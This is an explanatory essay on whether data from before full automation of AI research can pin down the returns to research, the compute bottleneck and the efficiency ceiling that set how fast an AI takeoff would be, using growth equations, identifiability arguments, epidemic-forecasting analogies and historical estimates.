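# Can data from before full automation of AI research settle how fast AI takeoff would be?

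## The disagreement and the three numbers behind it

AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems speed up AI progress by doing AI research. Some researchers think years of progress could fit into months, while others expect a modest speed-up that soon ends. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Nobody has observed one, so researchers rely on models, and they take most of the numbers in them from years in which humans did the research.

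The loop starts with the labour of AI research, which includes proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. Once AI systems can do part of that work, a company can get more labour by running more copies on its own chips. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, provided that expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's systems do. The leading companies employ thousands. The larger workforce then finds improvements that make the next systems more capable or cheaper to run, which enlarges the workforce again. Many models of takeoff start at full automation, when AI systems can do every task in AI research without human labour.

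Progress comes from both hardware and software. New chips depend on manufacturing and construction that take years, whereas a company can put a better algorithm to work almost at once. The dispute is over whether the loop can run fast without new chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, isolates this question by assuming that the stock of hardware stays constant from full automation onwards. If progress still accelerates, the result is a software intelligence explosion. Real companies would keep buying chips, so the assumption is cautious in that respect. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah, Irpan and colleagues, notes this, but also notes that the simplest models err in the other direction because they count only thinking as an input to research, although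 experiments use a lot of compute too.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the loop with invented numbers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips run two AI researchers. Suppose the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that eighteen. The doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. Now suppose each doubling needs only 50% more papers than the last. The doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and keep shrinking so quickly that the arithmetic gives infinite efficiency after eight months, though in reality some other limit would stop the growth first. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, and the outcome depends on whether they get harder faster than the workforce grows.

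### The equation and its threshold

The standard equation for this comes from the economist Charles Jones, who in 1995 used a version of it to describe technological progress in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

- A is software efficiency, meaning how much capability a given amount of compute yields. dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- E is the effective research input: the work of all researchers, human or AI, in a common unit.
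- λ (lambda) measures how much more progress a larger research effort yields at one moment. If λ is 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress. If λ is below 1, it brings less, because researchers duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how fast progress gets harder as efficiency rises. If E stays the same, each doubling of A divides the growth rate of A by 2^β.

Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of A, meaning its proportional rise per unit of time, as A^(−β) · E^λ. While humans do the research, E grows about as fast as companies can add researchers. After full automation, with hardware fixed, E is proportional to A, because doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting A for E then gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β).

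If λ is larger than β, every rise in A raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress fades. Researchers usually state the condition through the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, fades when r is below 1, and continues at a steady exponential rate when r is exactly 1. The ratio also has a direct meaning, which is the number of doublings of software efficiency obtained from each doubling of cumulative research input. In the example with the papers, where λ is 1, the fizzle corresponds to an r of about 0.63 and the explosion to an r of about 1.7. (The letter is not standard. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes r for 1 + λ − β, which happens to have the same threshold.)

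The value of r alone does not determine how fast takeoff would be. Eth and Davidson give an example in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Later doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so progress fizzles, but efficiency still rises about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. When r is above 1, the speed of the explosion depends on the difference λ − β, which r does not fix. With λ at 1 and β at two thirds, r is 1.5 and each doubling takes about 21% less time than the one before. If both exponents are halved, r is still 1.5, but each doubling takes only about 11% less time. Two forecasters can therefore agree on r and still disagree about how many months takeoff would last.

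The step from A to E is also somewhat doubtful. It is safe enough if A rises because the same systems become cheaper to run. If A rises because the systems become more capable, the step requires a judgment about how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth, and Chan and colleagues concede that treating the two as proportional is questionable. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the usual equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He separates efficiency, which lets a company run more AI labour on the tasks AI can already do, from capability, which widens the set of such tasks. In his model, an explosion needs returns above 1 on both.

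An explosion can happen in his model even though it never reaches full automation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for an explosion that also covers partial automation: with outside inputs held constant, a 1% rise in A has to raise dA/dt by more than 1%. Under this condition, even full automation does not lead to an explosion if the difficulty of finding ideas rises quickly enough or some other input runs short, though I. J. Good thought the machine's ability alone would be sufficient.

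### The compute bottleneck and the efficiency ceiling

Experimental compute is the input most likely to run short. A researcher with an idea for a better training method has to try it, and the trial occupies chips. The compute bottleneck is the limit that a fixed supply of compute for experiments puts on what additional research labour can achieve. To include it, economists make E depend on research labour L and experimental compute C:

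E = [a·L^ρ + (1−a)·C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here a is a weight between 0 and 1, and ρ (rho) sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), which measures how easily labour can replace compute. A simple forecasting model from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses the middle case, σ = 1, where the formula becomes L^a · C^(1−a). If C is fixed, doubling labour multiplies E by only 2^a, and progress accelerates only if a·λ is larger than β. If a is one half, r must be above 2. Below σ = 1, labour and compute are complements. With C fixed, more labour eventually adds almost nothing, so E levels off and the growth rate of A falls, however high r is. Above σ = 1, enough labour can replace the missing compute.

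All of this assumes that C is fixed, which it may not be. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more experiments every month. That holds if small experiments remain informative. If a useful experiment has to be some fixed fraction of the size of the largest training run, a fixed stock of chips can run the same number of experiments however good the algorithms become. Chan and colleagues say that, based on the limited data available, a software intelligence explosion is not possible in this second case, and that nobody knows whether this is the case we are in.

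The third number is the efficiency ceiling, the highest software efficiency attainable on given hardware. Forecasters usually state it as the number of factors of ten above the level at full automation. As A approaches the ceiling, r has to fall below 1 and eventually to zero, so the ceiling determines how long an explosion could last. Ord uses a textbook equation to show that the ceiling may have little visible effect early on. In the equation, growth is kA − kA²/K, where k is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. While A is a small fraction of K, the second term is close to zero, and the curve looks like an exponential with no limit.

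The efficiency ceiling and the compute bottleneck are both easy to confuse with ordinary diminishing returns. With a constant β, each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last by the same factor, but enough research always produces another doubling, whereas at the ceiling no amount of research would. In a compute bottleneck, there are still ideas and enough researchers to pursue them, but not enough chips. Extra chips would relieve the bottleneck but would not change β.

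Chan and colleagues also list factors that these three numbers leave out: shortages of data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time, such as training runs of three months or more. Ord emphasizes the last of these. He argues that growth cannot go to infinity unless the time for each cycle of the loop shrinks towards zero, and he thinks such growth is harder to achieve than the economic models imply.

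### What it takes to identify a number

A parameter is identifiable if different values would produce observably different data. It is practically identifiable if the available data, despite their noise, are enough to distinguish those values.

Suppose someone wants to work out a car's top speed from watching only its first few metres. If air resistance sets the top speed, those metres contain some information, because air resistance acts from the start. But it grows with the square of speed, so at 10 km/h a car with a top speed of 200 km/h meets only a four-hundredth of the resistance it meets at top speed. A perfect instrument could work out the top speed from that small effect, but a person with a stopwatch could not, so the top speed is identifiable but not practically identifiable. If the car also has an electronic limiter that cuts in at 180 km/h, its first metres are exactly the same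 as they would be without the limiter, and no instrument would help. The observer would have to watch the car at higher speeds or find out about the limiter some other way, such as from the manual.

Data can also determine a ratio without determining its parts. In Tadepalli's model, efficiency and capability both depend on a general level of technology. That level has no natural unit, so data can determine its exponents only up to a common scale. The returns are ratios of those exponents, so the common scale cancels and data can determine them directly.

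### Who expects what

Eth and Davidson think a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely" if hardware stayed constant, but add that nobody can be confident either way. They base this on historical data, which seems to show software improving faster than research effort grew. After they adjust for constant hardware, though, their best guess for r is a range that includes 1. Davidson and Thomas Houlden have since modelled how fast and how large such an explosion would be.

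The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published the *AI Futures Model* in 2025. In this model, a fast takeoff comes mainly from research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, because better coding helps less and less once experimental compute is scarce. Its simulations range from a takeoff of a few months to one that fizzles and needs more compute to reach superintelligence. Eli Lifland, a co-author, gives a 30% chance of going from full automation of coding to superintelligence within a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author, says he trusts the model less on takeoff than on when the milestones will arrive.

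Some sceptics expect diminishing returns to stop the loop, with r below 1 from the start or soon afterwards. Others point to compute, because past software gains came while the supply of chips was growing fast, and many of those gains might not have happened without that growth. Shah and colleagues also cite economists, among them William Nordhaus and Daron Acemoglu, who doubt that AI will bring very rapid growth any time soon. Those forecasts are weaker evidence here than they may seem, because they are about the whole economy, which could grow slowly even if AI software improved very quickly.

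Much recent work falls between these views. Tadepalli's simulations produce an explosion in 49% of draws. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop is currently too weak to sustain acceleration by itself but seems to be getting stronger. Chan and colleagues, writing in September 2026, call the evidence "preliminary and sometimes mixed" but still conclude that the loop could overcome the frictions. Their coauthors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic. Eth and Davidson are also coauthors, so the paper is not a neutral verdict on Forethought's position.

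### Data from before full automation

Pre-automation data means everything observable before full automation, including past trends in algorithms and research staff, company accounts, and experiments that someone could run next month. It also includes data from the present, when AI already does part of the research. By Anthropic's own measure, AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026.

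Eth and Davidson argue that data from before full automation can inform r because the definition of r doesn't specify who does the research. Today r relates the growth of software efficiency to human effort, and after full automation the same relation would hold with AI effort instead. This requires r to stay roughly the same when AIs replace human researchers and the number of researchers grows enormously. It also requires separating the researchers' contribution from that of the growing supply of chips, but the two rose together in the historical record.

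## Mathematical limits on what the data can show

Even an error-free monthly record of software efficiency, research labour and experimental compute for the whole history of deep learning would leave some of the numbers that govern takeoff undetermined. Several different values of these numbers would produce the same record but lead to different outcomes after full automation. Illustrative arithmetic can identify these numbers, but its results are not forecasts.

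### Returns to research

The record is easiest to interpret during balanced growth, when research inputs and software efficiency each grow at a constant rate. The growth rate of efficiency, g_A, equals A^(−β) · E^λ. Taking logarithms and asking how fast each side changes gives

d(log g_A)/dt = λ·g_E − β·g_A

where g_E is the growth rate of the research input. The first term is the push from extra research effort, and the second is the drag as ideas get harder to find. When g_A is constant, the left side is zero, so the two terms cancel and

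g_A / g_E = λ/β = r

The two growth rates therefore determine r. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months and research input doubles every 6.2 months, r is about 1.4.

But halving both λ and β halves both terms, so they still cancel. The level of g_A doesn't determine their sizes either, because the unit of research input is arbitrary, and changing it can offset the change in λ and β. Even a perfect record of balanced growth, however long, can therefore determine only the ratio of λ to β, not their individual sizes.

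The sizes matter for the timetable. Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of central estimates from three subfields of AI research. Halving both gives 0.70 and 0.505. In each case r is 1.39, and each pair fits the balanced history equally well. After full automation, though, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), and λ − β is 0.39 for the first pair and 0.195 for the second. If g₀ is the growth rate at full automation, the time until progress is ten times as fast is

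0.9 / ((λ − β)·g₀)

The formula holds because the inverse of the growth rate, 1/g, falls linearly at a rate of λ − β. Progress is ten times as fast once 1/g has fallen to a tenth of its starting value. If efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months, g₀ is about 0.154 per month, and progress becomes ten times as fast after about 15 months with the first pair and 30 months with the second.

Chan and colleagues' own estimate is about 17 months. They add up the lengths of successive doublings, each about 76% as long as the one before, and let the first doubling take the full 4.5 months. In the continuous formula, the pace already rises during the first doubling, which explains nearly all of the difference between 15 and 17 months. By the end, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

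With the first pair, efficiency has to rise about 370-fold before progress is ten times as fast, and with the second, about 130,000-fold. If the efficiency ceiling were 10,000 times the starting level, the second explosion would hit it before progress became ten times as fast.

The larger values are somewhat doubtful. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling research effort immediately more than doubles the rate of progress, yet Chan and colleagues themselves list duplicated effort among the frictions. If λ is at most 1 and r stays at 1.39, then λ − β is at most 0.28, and the tenfold point is at least 21 months away. If the equation holds, a forecaster can use balanced growth to determine whether progress would accelerate, but not which of these timetables is right.

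A change in the growth rate of the research input would separate λ from β. If companies froze their research effort after a long stretch of balanced growth, the first term would vanish, and growth in efficiency would decline at a speed set by β alone. A year later it would be at 35% of its old rate if β is 1.01 and at 52% if β is 0.505. If the research input instead suddenly began to grow twice as fast, growth in efficiency would eventually double under either pair of exponents. After three months it would be up 44% with the larger exponents and 23% with the smaller ones, but after two years the results would be almost indistinguishable again.

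So the useful evidence lies in the months after a change, and an average growth rate over several years would miss it. The change also has to be the only one in that period. If a company starts hiring faster in the same quarter that it discovers a productive new method, we can't tell from the efficiency record which of the two raised the growth rate.

### The compute bottleneck

The record can be even less informative about how well compute and labour can replace each other. In the formula for the effective research input E, doubling both doubles E whatever ρ is, so a company that always added chips and researchers in the same proportion would produce no evidence about ρ.

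If the proportion changes, the data do carry information about ρ, but a small change carries very little. Take equal weights (a = 0.5), set labour, compute and E to 1 at the start, and then raise labour while compute stays fixed:

| ρ | σ | E after labour doubles | E after labour grows a millionfold | Limit of E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 24 | 32 |
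| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.41 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 1,000 | none |
| +0.2 | 1.25 | 1.43 | 42,000 | none |

The results for ρ = −0.2 and ρ = +0.2 differ by 2.4% after labour doubles, but by a factor of about 1,800 after it increases a millionfold. A takeoff could conceivably involve an increase that large, because the number of researchers would keep growing after rising from thousands to millions.

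A small error in labour's weight, a, is enough to hide the 2.4% difference. If ρ is −0.2 and a is 0.535 instead of 0.5, doubling labour raises E by 43%, the same as when ρ is +0.2 and the weights are equal. A second doubling would put the two cases about 5% apart. A millionfold increase in labour would multiply E by about 32 if ρ is −0.2 and by about 42,000 if ρ is +0.2.

Economists have mostly worked at the uninformative end of this range. Tom Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), notes that estimates of ρ often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. He calls extrapolating from there to an explosion "truly heroic", and adds that nobody has tested the formula over such a wide range. He guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, based mainly on what he thinks an unlimited supply of researchers could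 do with today's chips. He considers the difference between those two values small until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That threshold seems a little high, because under the formula the results already differ threefold when labour has grown 1,000-fold.

The ratio of labour to compute in AI research has changed by much more than twofold. A commenter on Davidson's post estimates that the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in thirteen years, while the labour on frontier AI, counted as parallel workers, grew by three or four. On those figures, labour per unit of compute fell by a factor of at least ten thousand. Such a large change could be much better evidence than a factory's accounts, but it runs in the opposite direction from takeoff, when labour would become abundant and compute scarce.

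The same commenter disputes the assumption that labour and compute start out balanced. In the commenter's example, a world has today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than an ordinary employee. Using the formula with equal weights and a strongly negative ρ, Bob could conclude that billions of superintelligent colleagues would speed up progress only about fourfold. Yet the real AI industry already works far more than four times as fast as Bob would. The limits in the table therefore depend on a further unknown, which is where a company sits between a shortage of labour and a shortage of compute.

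Large swings in the ratio would still not be sufficient, because research methods changed during the same years. Economists met this obstacle long before anyone applied it to AI. Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez, in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change* (1978), studied how to separate the elasticity of substitution from biased technical change, meaning change that raises the productivity of one input more than that of another. As the economists Oberfield and Raval summarise the result, time series of output, inputs and marginal products cannot identify the elasticity by themselves. (An input's marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of it. Economists usually infer it from what companies pay.)

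For example, suppose compute per researcher rises fourfold over some years, and compute's share of research spending rises from 50% to 57%. Two explanations fit these figures equally well. The first is that ρ is +0.2 and neither input gained productivity relative to the other. As compute became plentiful, companies substituted it for labour and spent a larger share of their budget on it. The second is that ρ is −0.2, but better tools made an hour of research labour sixteen times as productive relative to a unit of compute. Compute then became the scarce input despite the extra chips, so its share of spending rose.

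Data on output do not show which value of ρ is correct. Each year provides two facts, the level of output and the relative marginal products of labour and compute, but also adds two unknowns, the productivity of each input. Any value of ρ other than exactly zero therefore fits the data under some history of the two productivities. More years of data don't help, because each year adds as many unknowns as facts.

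To get an estimate, researchers have to restrict those unknown histories. The simplest restriction is that technical change favours neither input. Oberfield and Raval report that, for labour and capital in the US economy, this assumption led one early study to an elasticity of 1, while later studies that allowed for bias found 0.5 to 0.9. A comparison across countries found 1.25. The example's values, 0.83 and 1.25, are both within the range of these estimates, but they fall on opposite sides of 1, the line between a hard limit and no limit.

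Many of the later studies assume that the bias follows a straight line over time and attribute any movement around that line to substitution. Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, object that this assumes the problem away. A straight line would be especially hard to defend in AI research because, according to Chan and colleagues, AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, which was not true even a year earlier.

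Some economists are more optimistic. *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change* (Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman, 2010) tested estimation methods on simulated data with known true values, and found conditions under which a researcher can recover both the elasticity and the bias. Estimating the production formula together with the equations for what companies pay helps, as does measuring every variable relative to a common base point. But *Non-Balanced Growth and Production Technology Estimation* (2012), by the same three economists, showed that the estimated elasticity can be badly wrong if a researcher imposes the wrong form of technical change. Models often impose such a form because they assume balanced growth. This is awkward for AI, since the same assumption makes r easy to calculate.

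The alternative is to find a change in prices that is unrelated to changes in research methods, which is the condition Oberfield and Raval give. An unexpected chip shortage might qualify if it raised the price of compute while researchers kept using the same techniques. AI adds another difficulty. A manufacturer can count its output, but an AI company can't observe E directly. It sees only the effect of E on software efficiency, which also depends on λ and β, so an error in those exponents would cause an error in the estimate of ρ.

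Even a sound estimate might apply to the wrong length of time. Davidson notes that studies over longer periods tend to find higher values of ρ. One possible reason is that a factory that doubles its workers but not its machines is crowded at first and reorganises later. He suggests that automated researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. If so, the response in the first month after an increase in labour would exaggerate the bottleneck.

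### The efficiency ceiling

How much we could learn about the efficiency ceiling from early data depends on how the ceiling slows progress before efficiency reaches it. The textbook curve that Ord uses multiplies the growth rate by (1 − A/A_max), where A is efficiency and A_max is the ceiling. If the ceiling is twelve factors of ten above today's efficiency, then after three factors of ten A is a billionth of A_max, so the ceiling has reduced the growth rate by one part in a billion. Even after eleven factors of ten, it has reduced the growth rate by only 10%.

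Alternatively, growth might fall in proportion to the logarithm of A. Each of the twelve factors of ten would then lower growth by the same amount, so growth would be down 25% after three of them. The textbook curve suits a hard minimum, such as the least computation a task needs under any algorithm, which makes little difference until researchers get close to it. The logarithmic version suits a finite stock of possible improvements that researchers gradually exhaust. Nobody knows which is more accurate for AI software.

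This difference determines whether early data can be used to distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. For example, the ceiling might be at six factors of ten or at twelve. After three factors of ten, the lower ceiling would have reduced growth by 0.1% on the textbook curve and by 50% on the logarithmic version. No realistic measurement of algorithmic progress would detect a 0.1% change, but a 50% change might be visible even in poor data.

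A visible slowdown would still not prove that a ceiling exists. Ordinary diminishing returns, with β only about 0.04 higher than assumed, would also reduce growth by 25% after three factors of ten. After six, growth would be down 50% with the logarithmic ceiling and 44% with the higher β. After nine, the figures would be 75% and 58%. The two explanations differ greatly only at the ceiling, where growth would stop in one case and continue at about a third of its original rate in the other.

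Epidemiologists have faced a similar problem with real data. An epidemic also grows exponentially at first, and forecasters want to know when it will peak and how many people it will infect. If nothing else stops it, it ends when too few susceptible people remain, much like the effect of the factor (1 − A/A_max). *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) could leave this effect out of its calculations for the first wave of COVID-19 because so small a share of the population was infected.

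They concentrated on lockdowns instead. In their model, people enter confinement at one rate, and those who have essential jobs or break the rules leave it at another. If confinement is strong enough, infections reach a peak and decline. If it is too weak, infections keep growing exponentially at a lower rate until the supply of susceptible people runs down. The curve bends downwards in both cases, so a slowdown alone does not show that the epidemic is under control.

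Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spain's daily figures up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks into the lockdown. The model fitted the past data well, but it gave only a 26% chance that the measures would produce a peak. Its 95% range ran from a flattening curve to exponential growth. Active cases peaked around 18 April. This doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended, so the forecast was based on conditions that no longer applied.

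To check whether bad data explained the wide range, Castro and colleagues also tested the statistical method on complete, noiseless data from an artificial epidemic, generated from the model with settings under which confinement fails. Using only the growth phase, the method still gave confinement a 3% chance of success and produced a wide range of possible paths. Because the method allowed for errors that these data did not contain, the result shows a failure of practical identifiability, not that different settings would produce identical data. They also found that adding more days of data did not always narrow the forecast.

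The choice of curve can conceal this uncertainty. Castro and colleagues note that the logistic and Gompertz curves, which are often fitted to epidemics, always level off. They cannot represent an epidemic that slows and then keeps growing, so a forecaster who fits one will always find a final size. Likewise, anyone who fitted a logistic curve to AI efficiency would find a ceiling, even if efficiency were going to slow and then keep growing.

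Estimates of an epidemic's final size improve sharply around its turning point. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a paper on the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016, reports that the projected final size stabilized once the data extended slightly past the turning point. Outside knowledge could partly replace the missing observations. Mosquitoes become scarce from May each year, so the outbreak had probably passed its turning point before May 2016, and fixing a plausible date for that point improved the projection. For AI, the closest equivalent to this outside knowledge would be a physical or biological reference point for how efficient software can get.

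If anything, the comparison with epidemics understates how hard it is to forecast AI takeoff. Epidemiologists can study many earlier outbreaks from beginning to end and can measure some of their parameters separately, for example by using phone locations to see whether people stay at home. No AI takeoff has been completed, so forecasters can't check their methods against one.

### Doubts about the equation

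Each of these calculations also assumes that its equation is right. Different epidemic models can fit the same past data but forecast different futures, and takeoff equations have had less testing. Chan and colleagues concede that researchers have checked this type of model against growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than an intelligence explosion, and that it breaks down at the extreme, where infinite labour produces infinite progress in finite time. Cunningham and colleagues do not assume that λ and β are constant. They treat the strength of each link in the loop as a local slope that can change as inputs run short, so acceleration at one moment does not guarantee acceleration later.

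An alternative equation shows how much this could matter. In the standard one, a large enough research effort can produce any amount of progress, however short the time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks this is implausible. He gives the example of a robot factory, which can't double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers it hires, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let them do more of this at once.

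Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods for dividing research into useful parts and putting the results together. The effective research input is then either research effort or the capacity to use it in parallel, whichever is scarcer. He thinks effort has usually been scarcer, in which case his model and the standard one fit the history equally well.

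Suppose current methods can use at most a thousand times today's research effort at once, and λ is 1. While effort grows from today's level to 50 times that level, the limit has no effect. The standard equation and the equation with the limit give identical results, so even perfectly accurate data from this period can't reveal the limit. Suppose automation then raises effort to a million times today's level. Ignoring that ideas get harder to find, the standard equation predicts progress a million times as fast as today's, while the equation with the limit predicts progress only a thousand times as fast.

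The outcome depends on how quickly better technology raises the limit on parallel work. If the capacity for parallel work grows at least as fast as effective research effort, the standard result holds. If it grows more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology as a whole, growth still explodes, but more slowly. If it grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely. The growth rate of this capacity is an additional parameter, which Trammell says researchers have barely studied.

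Historical estimates of r are therefore informative in only one direction. If software efficiency has grown more slowly than research effort, research on fixed inputs would not produce an explosion under either the standard equation or Trammell's model. If efficiency has grown faster, the standard equation predicts an explosion, but in his model one may or may not follow. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion. He mainly objects to how confidently people predict one, and especially to the dates they give.

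Trammell gives two reasons why AI research might run into such a limit. First, some steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments to run at once but don't make any single experiment finish sooner. Second, researchers have to avoid duplicating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they produce. AI systems may be much better at this than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and logs immediately. Trammell accepts that the switch from human to machine research could therefore bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together, and the size of that jump could not be estimated from records of human research.

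Experiments might show at what group size additional AI agents mostly duplicate work. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. The fixed time is meant to separate the diminishing returns to extra agents from the growing difficulty of the problem. Researchers could also see how much the limit on useful group size rises with better coordination tools. But an experiment with a few thousand agents would measure that limit only near today's level of coordination, whereas a takeoff could involve millions of agents using tools that do not exist yet.

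## Historical trends in research effort and algorithmic progress

Estimating r from history requires the growth rates of research input and software efficiency, which nobody records directly. Researchers therefore use proxies, usually the number of papers or authors for research input and the fall in compute requirements for software efficiency. They then fit the standard equation to these proxies, which during balanced growth amounts to dividing one growth rate by the other.

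Economists had already applied the method to the whole US economy, where r comes out at about 0.3. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, extended it to software, and Eth and Davidson later based their case for an explosion on historical evidence of the same kind. For the research input, the 2024 paper counted everyone who had published on a subject in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly papers. It took the growth in efficiency from earlier studies of four fields:

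| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Ratio of growth rates | Fitted r (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

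(SAT solvers are programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true. Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of linear constraints.)

Some of these inputs rest on little evidence. For SAT solvers, the source study concluded only that better algorithms mattered at least as much as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined that with the usual two-year doubling of hardware performance and assumed that software improved at the same pace.

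The only efficiency figure for each field was its average growth over the whole period. One number can't determine an equation with several unknowns, so the researchers used Bayesian inference. They started from very broad assumptions about λ and β, which implied a 90% range for r from 0.03 to 37.5, and then gave more weight to the values that made the observed growth likely. In computer vision, this narrowed the range for r until its top was less than three times its bottom. The range for λ alone still ran from 0.29 to 6.0, because steady growth mainly constrains the ratio λ/β.

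It is a little suspicious that one observation narrows r so much, because the starting assumptions treated balanced growth as the typical case, and under balanced growth r has to be close to the ratio of the growth rates. Erdil and colleagues warn that with so little data the results depend on these assumptions, and that nobody can test whether the equation fits.

Chess is the one software field where the equation could be tested. Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, has a public record that includes 255 measurements of its efficiency between 2013 and 2024 and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so simple division gives an r of 2.4, which suggests an explosion. The more careful method, fitting the equation to the full record, gives 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which suggests a fizzle.

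The two differ because growth in Stockfish was not balanced. With the fitted exponents (λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48), extra testing raises the growth rate of efficiency much less than the increasing difficulty of finding ideas lowers it. The growth rate should therefore fall by about 17% a year, which a ten-year average conceals. Efficiency also jumped sharply in 2020, when the developers added a neural network to evaluate positions. For AI itself, researchers usually have only the average growth rate.

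### Estimates for AI research

Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), applied the Bayesian method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They counted papers instead of authors, since a more productive researcher tends to publish more. They selected the papers using OpenAlex, which labels papers by concept. For computer vision, they took papers with the labels "computer vision" and "deep learning", and for language models, those with "natural language processing" and "deep learning". For reinforcement learning, they used that label alone.

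The central estimate of r was above 1 in all three fields. It was highest for language models, where the whole 90% interval was also above 1. But the intervals were wide and overlapped considerably, so the ranking of the fields means little, and taken together the intervals include values on both sides of the threshold. Ho and Whitfill conclude that the estimates, taken at face value, make an explosion quite plausible, or at least hard to rule out, but they spend most of the article explaining why the estimates shouldn't be read that way.

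The older results already give one reason for doubt, since the central estimates of r for software range from 0.8 for chess to 3.5 for SAT solvers. Because r seems to differ between fields of software research, a forecaster has to decide which field automated AI research would resemble, or average over them. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 1.25 for software as a whole, citing Erdil and colleagues.

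Since the record doesn't determine λ, the model's builders also had to choose its value. They set it to 0.4, which makes β 0.32, and allowed for about a factor of ten of uncertainty in β. λ − β is then only 0.08. If efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months, progress would take about six years to become ten times as fast, compared with 15 months with Chan and colleagues' exponents. Both pairs of exponents come from the same tradition of historical estimates.

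### Errors in the research input

Language models have benefited a lot from research in other fields. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which let information skip layers of a neural network. The Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses them. The idea came largely from computer vision research, which a count of language papers leaves out.

Such an omission biases r only if the missing research grew at a different rate from the research in the count. It probably grew more slowly. Erdil and colleagues point out that a narrow measure of a new field often grows much faster than a broad one, because it starts from a lower base. The "deep learning" label may also inflate the measured growth, since a language researcher who switched to neural networks in 2015 would be counted as new effort. If language papers doubled every 12 months but all the relevant research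 doubled every 18, the true r would be one and a half times the estimate. Spillovers therefore probably make the paper-count estimates too low. They are hard to correct for, because adding all of computer vision would bring in many papers that never affected language models.

Paper counts are also an imperfect measure of research effort. They miss people who train models at companies and publish nothing, and Ho and Whitfill note that AI companies have been almost doubling their staff every year. If unpublished work grew faster than the literature, research input grew faster than the number of papers, and the estimates of r are too high. But a booming field may also attract people and papers of lower average value, in which case the count exaggerates the growth of useful research and the estimates of r are too low. It isn't clear which effect is larger. Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure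 built from OpenAI's staff and compute, which doesn't rely on paper counts but leaves out everyone outside the company.

The people who produce training data are even harder to count. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho argues that much of the improvement usually credited to algorithms may have come from better data. Specialist suppliers such as Surge AI, whose revenue had passed $1 billion by August 2025, do a lot of the work of producing this data. Few of the people involved write papers about natural language processing. Data production has presumably grown very fast in recent years, so leaving it out makes estimates of r too high.

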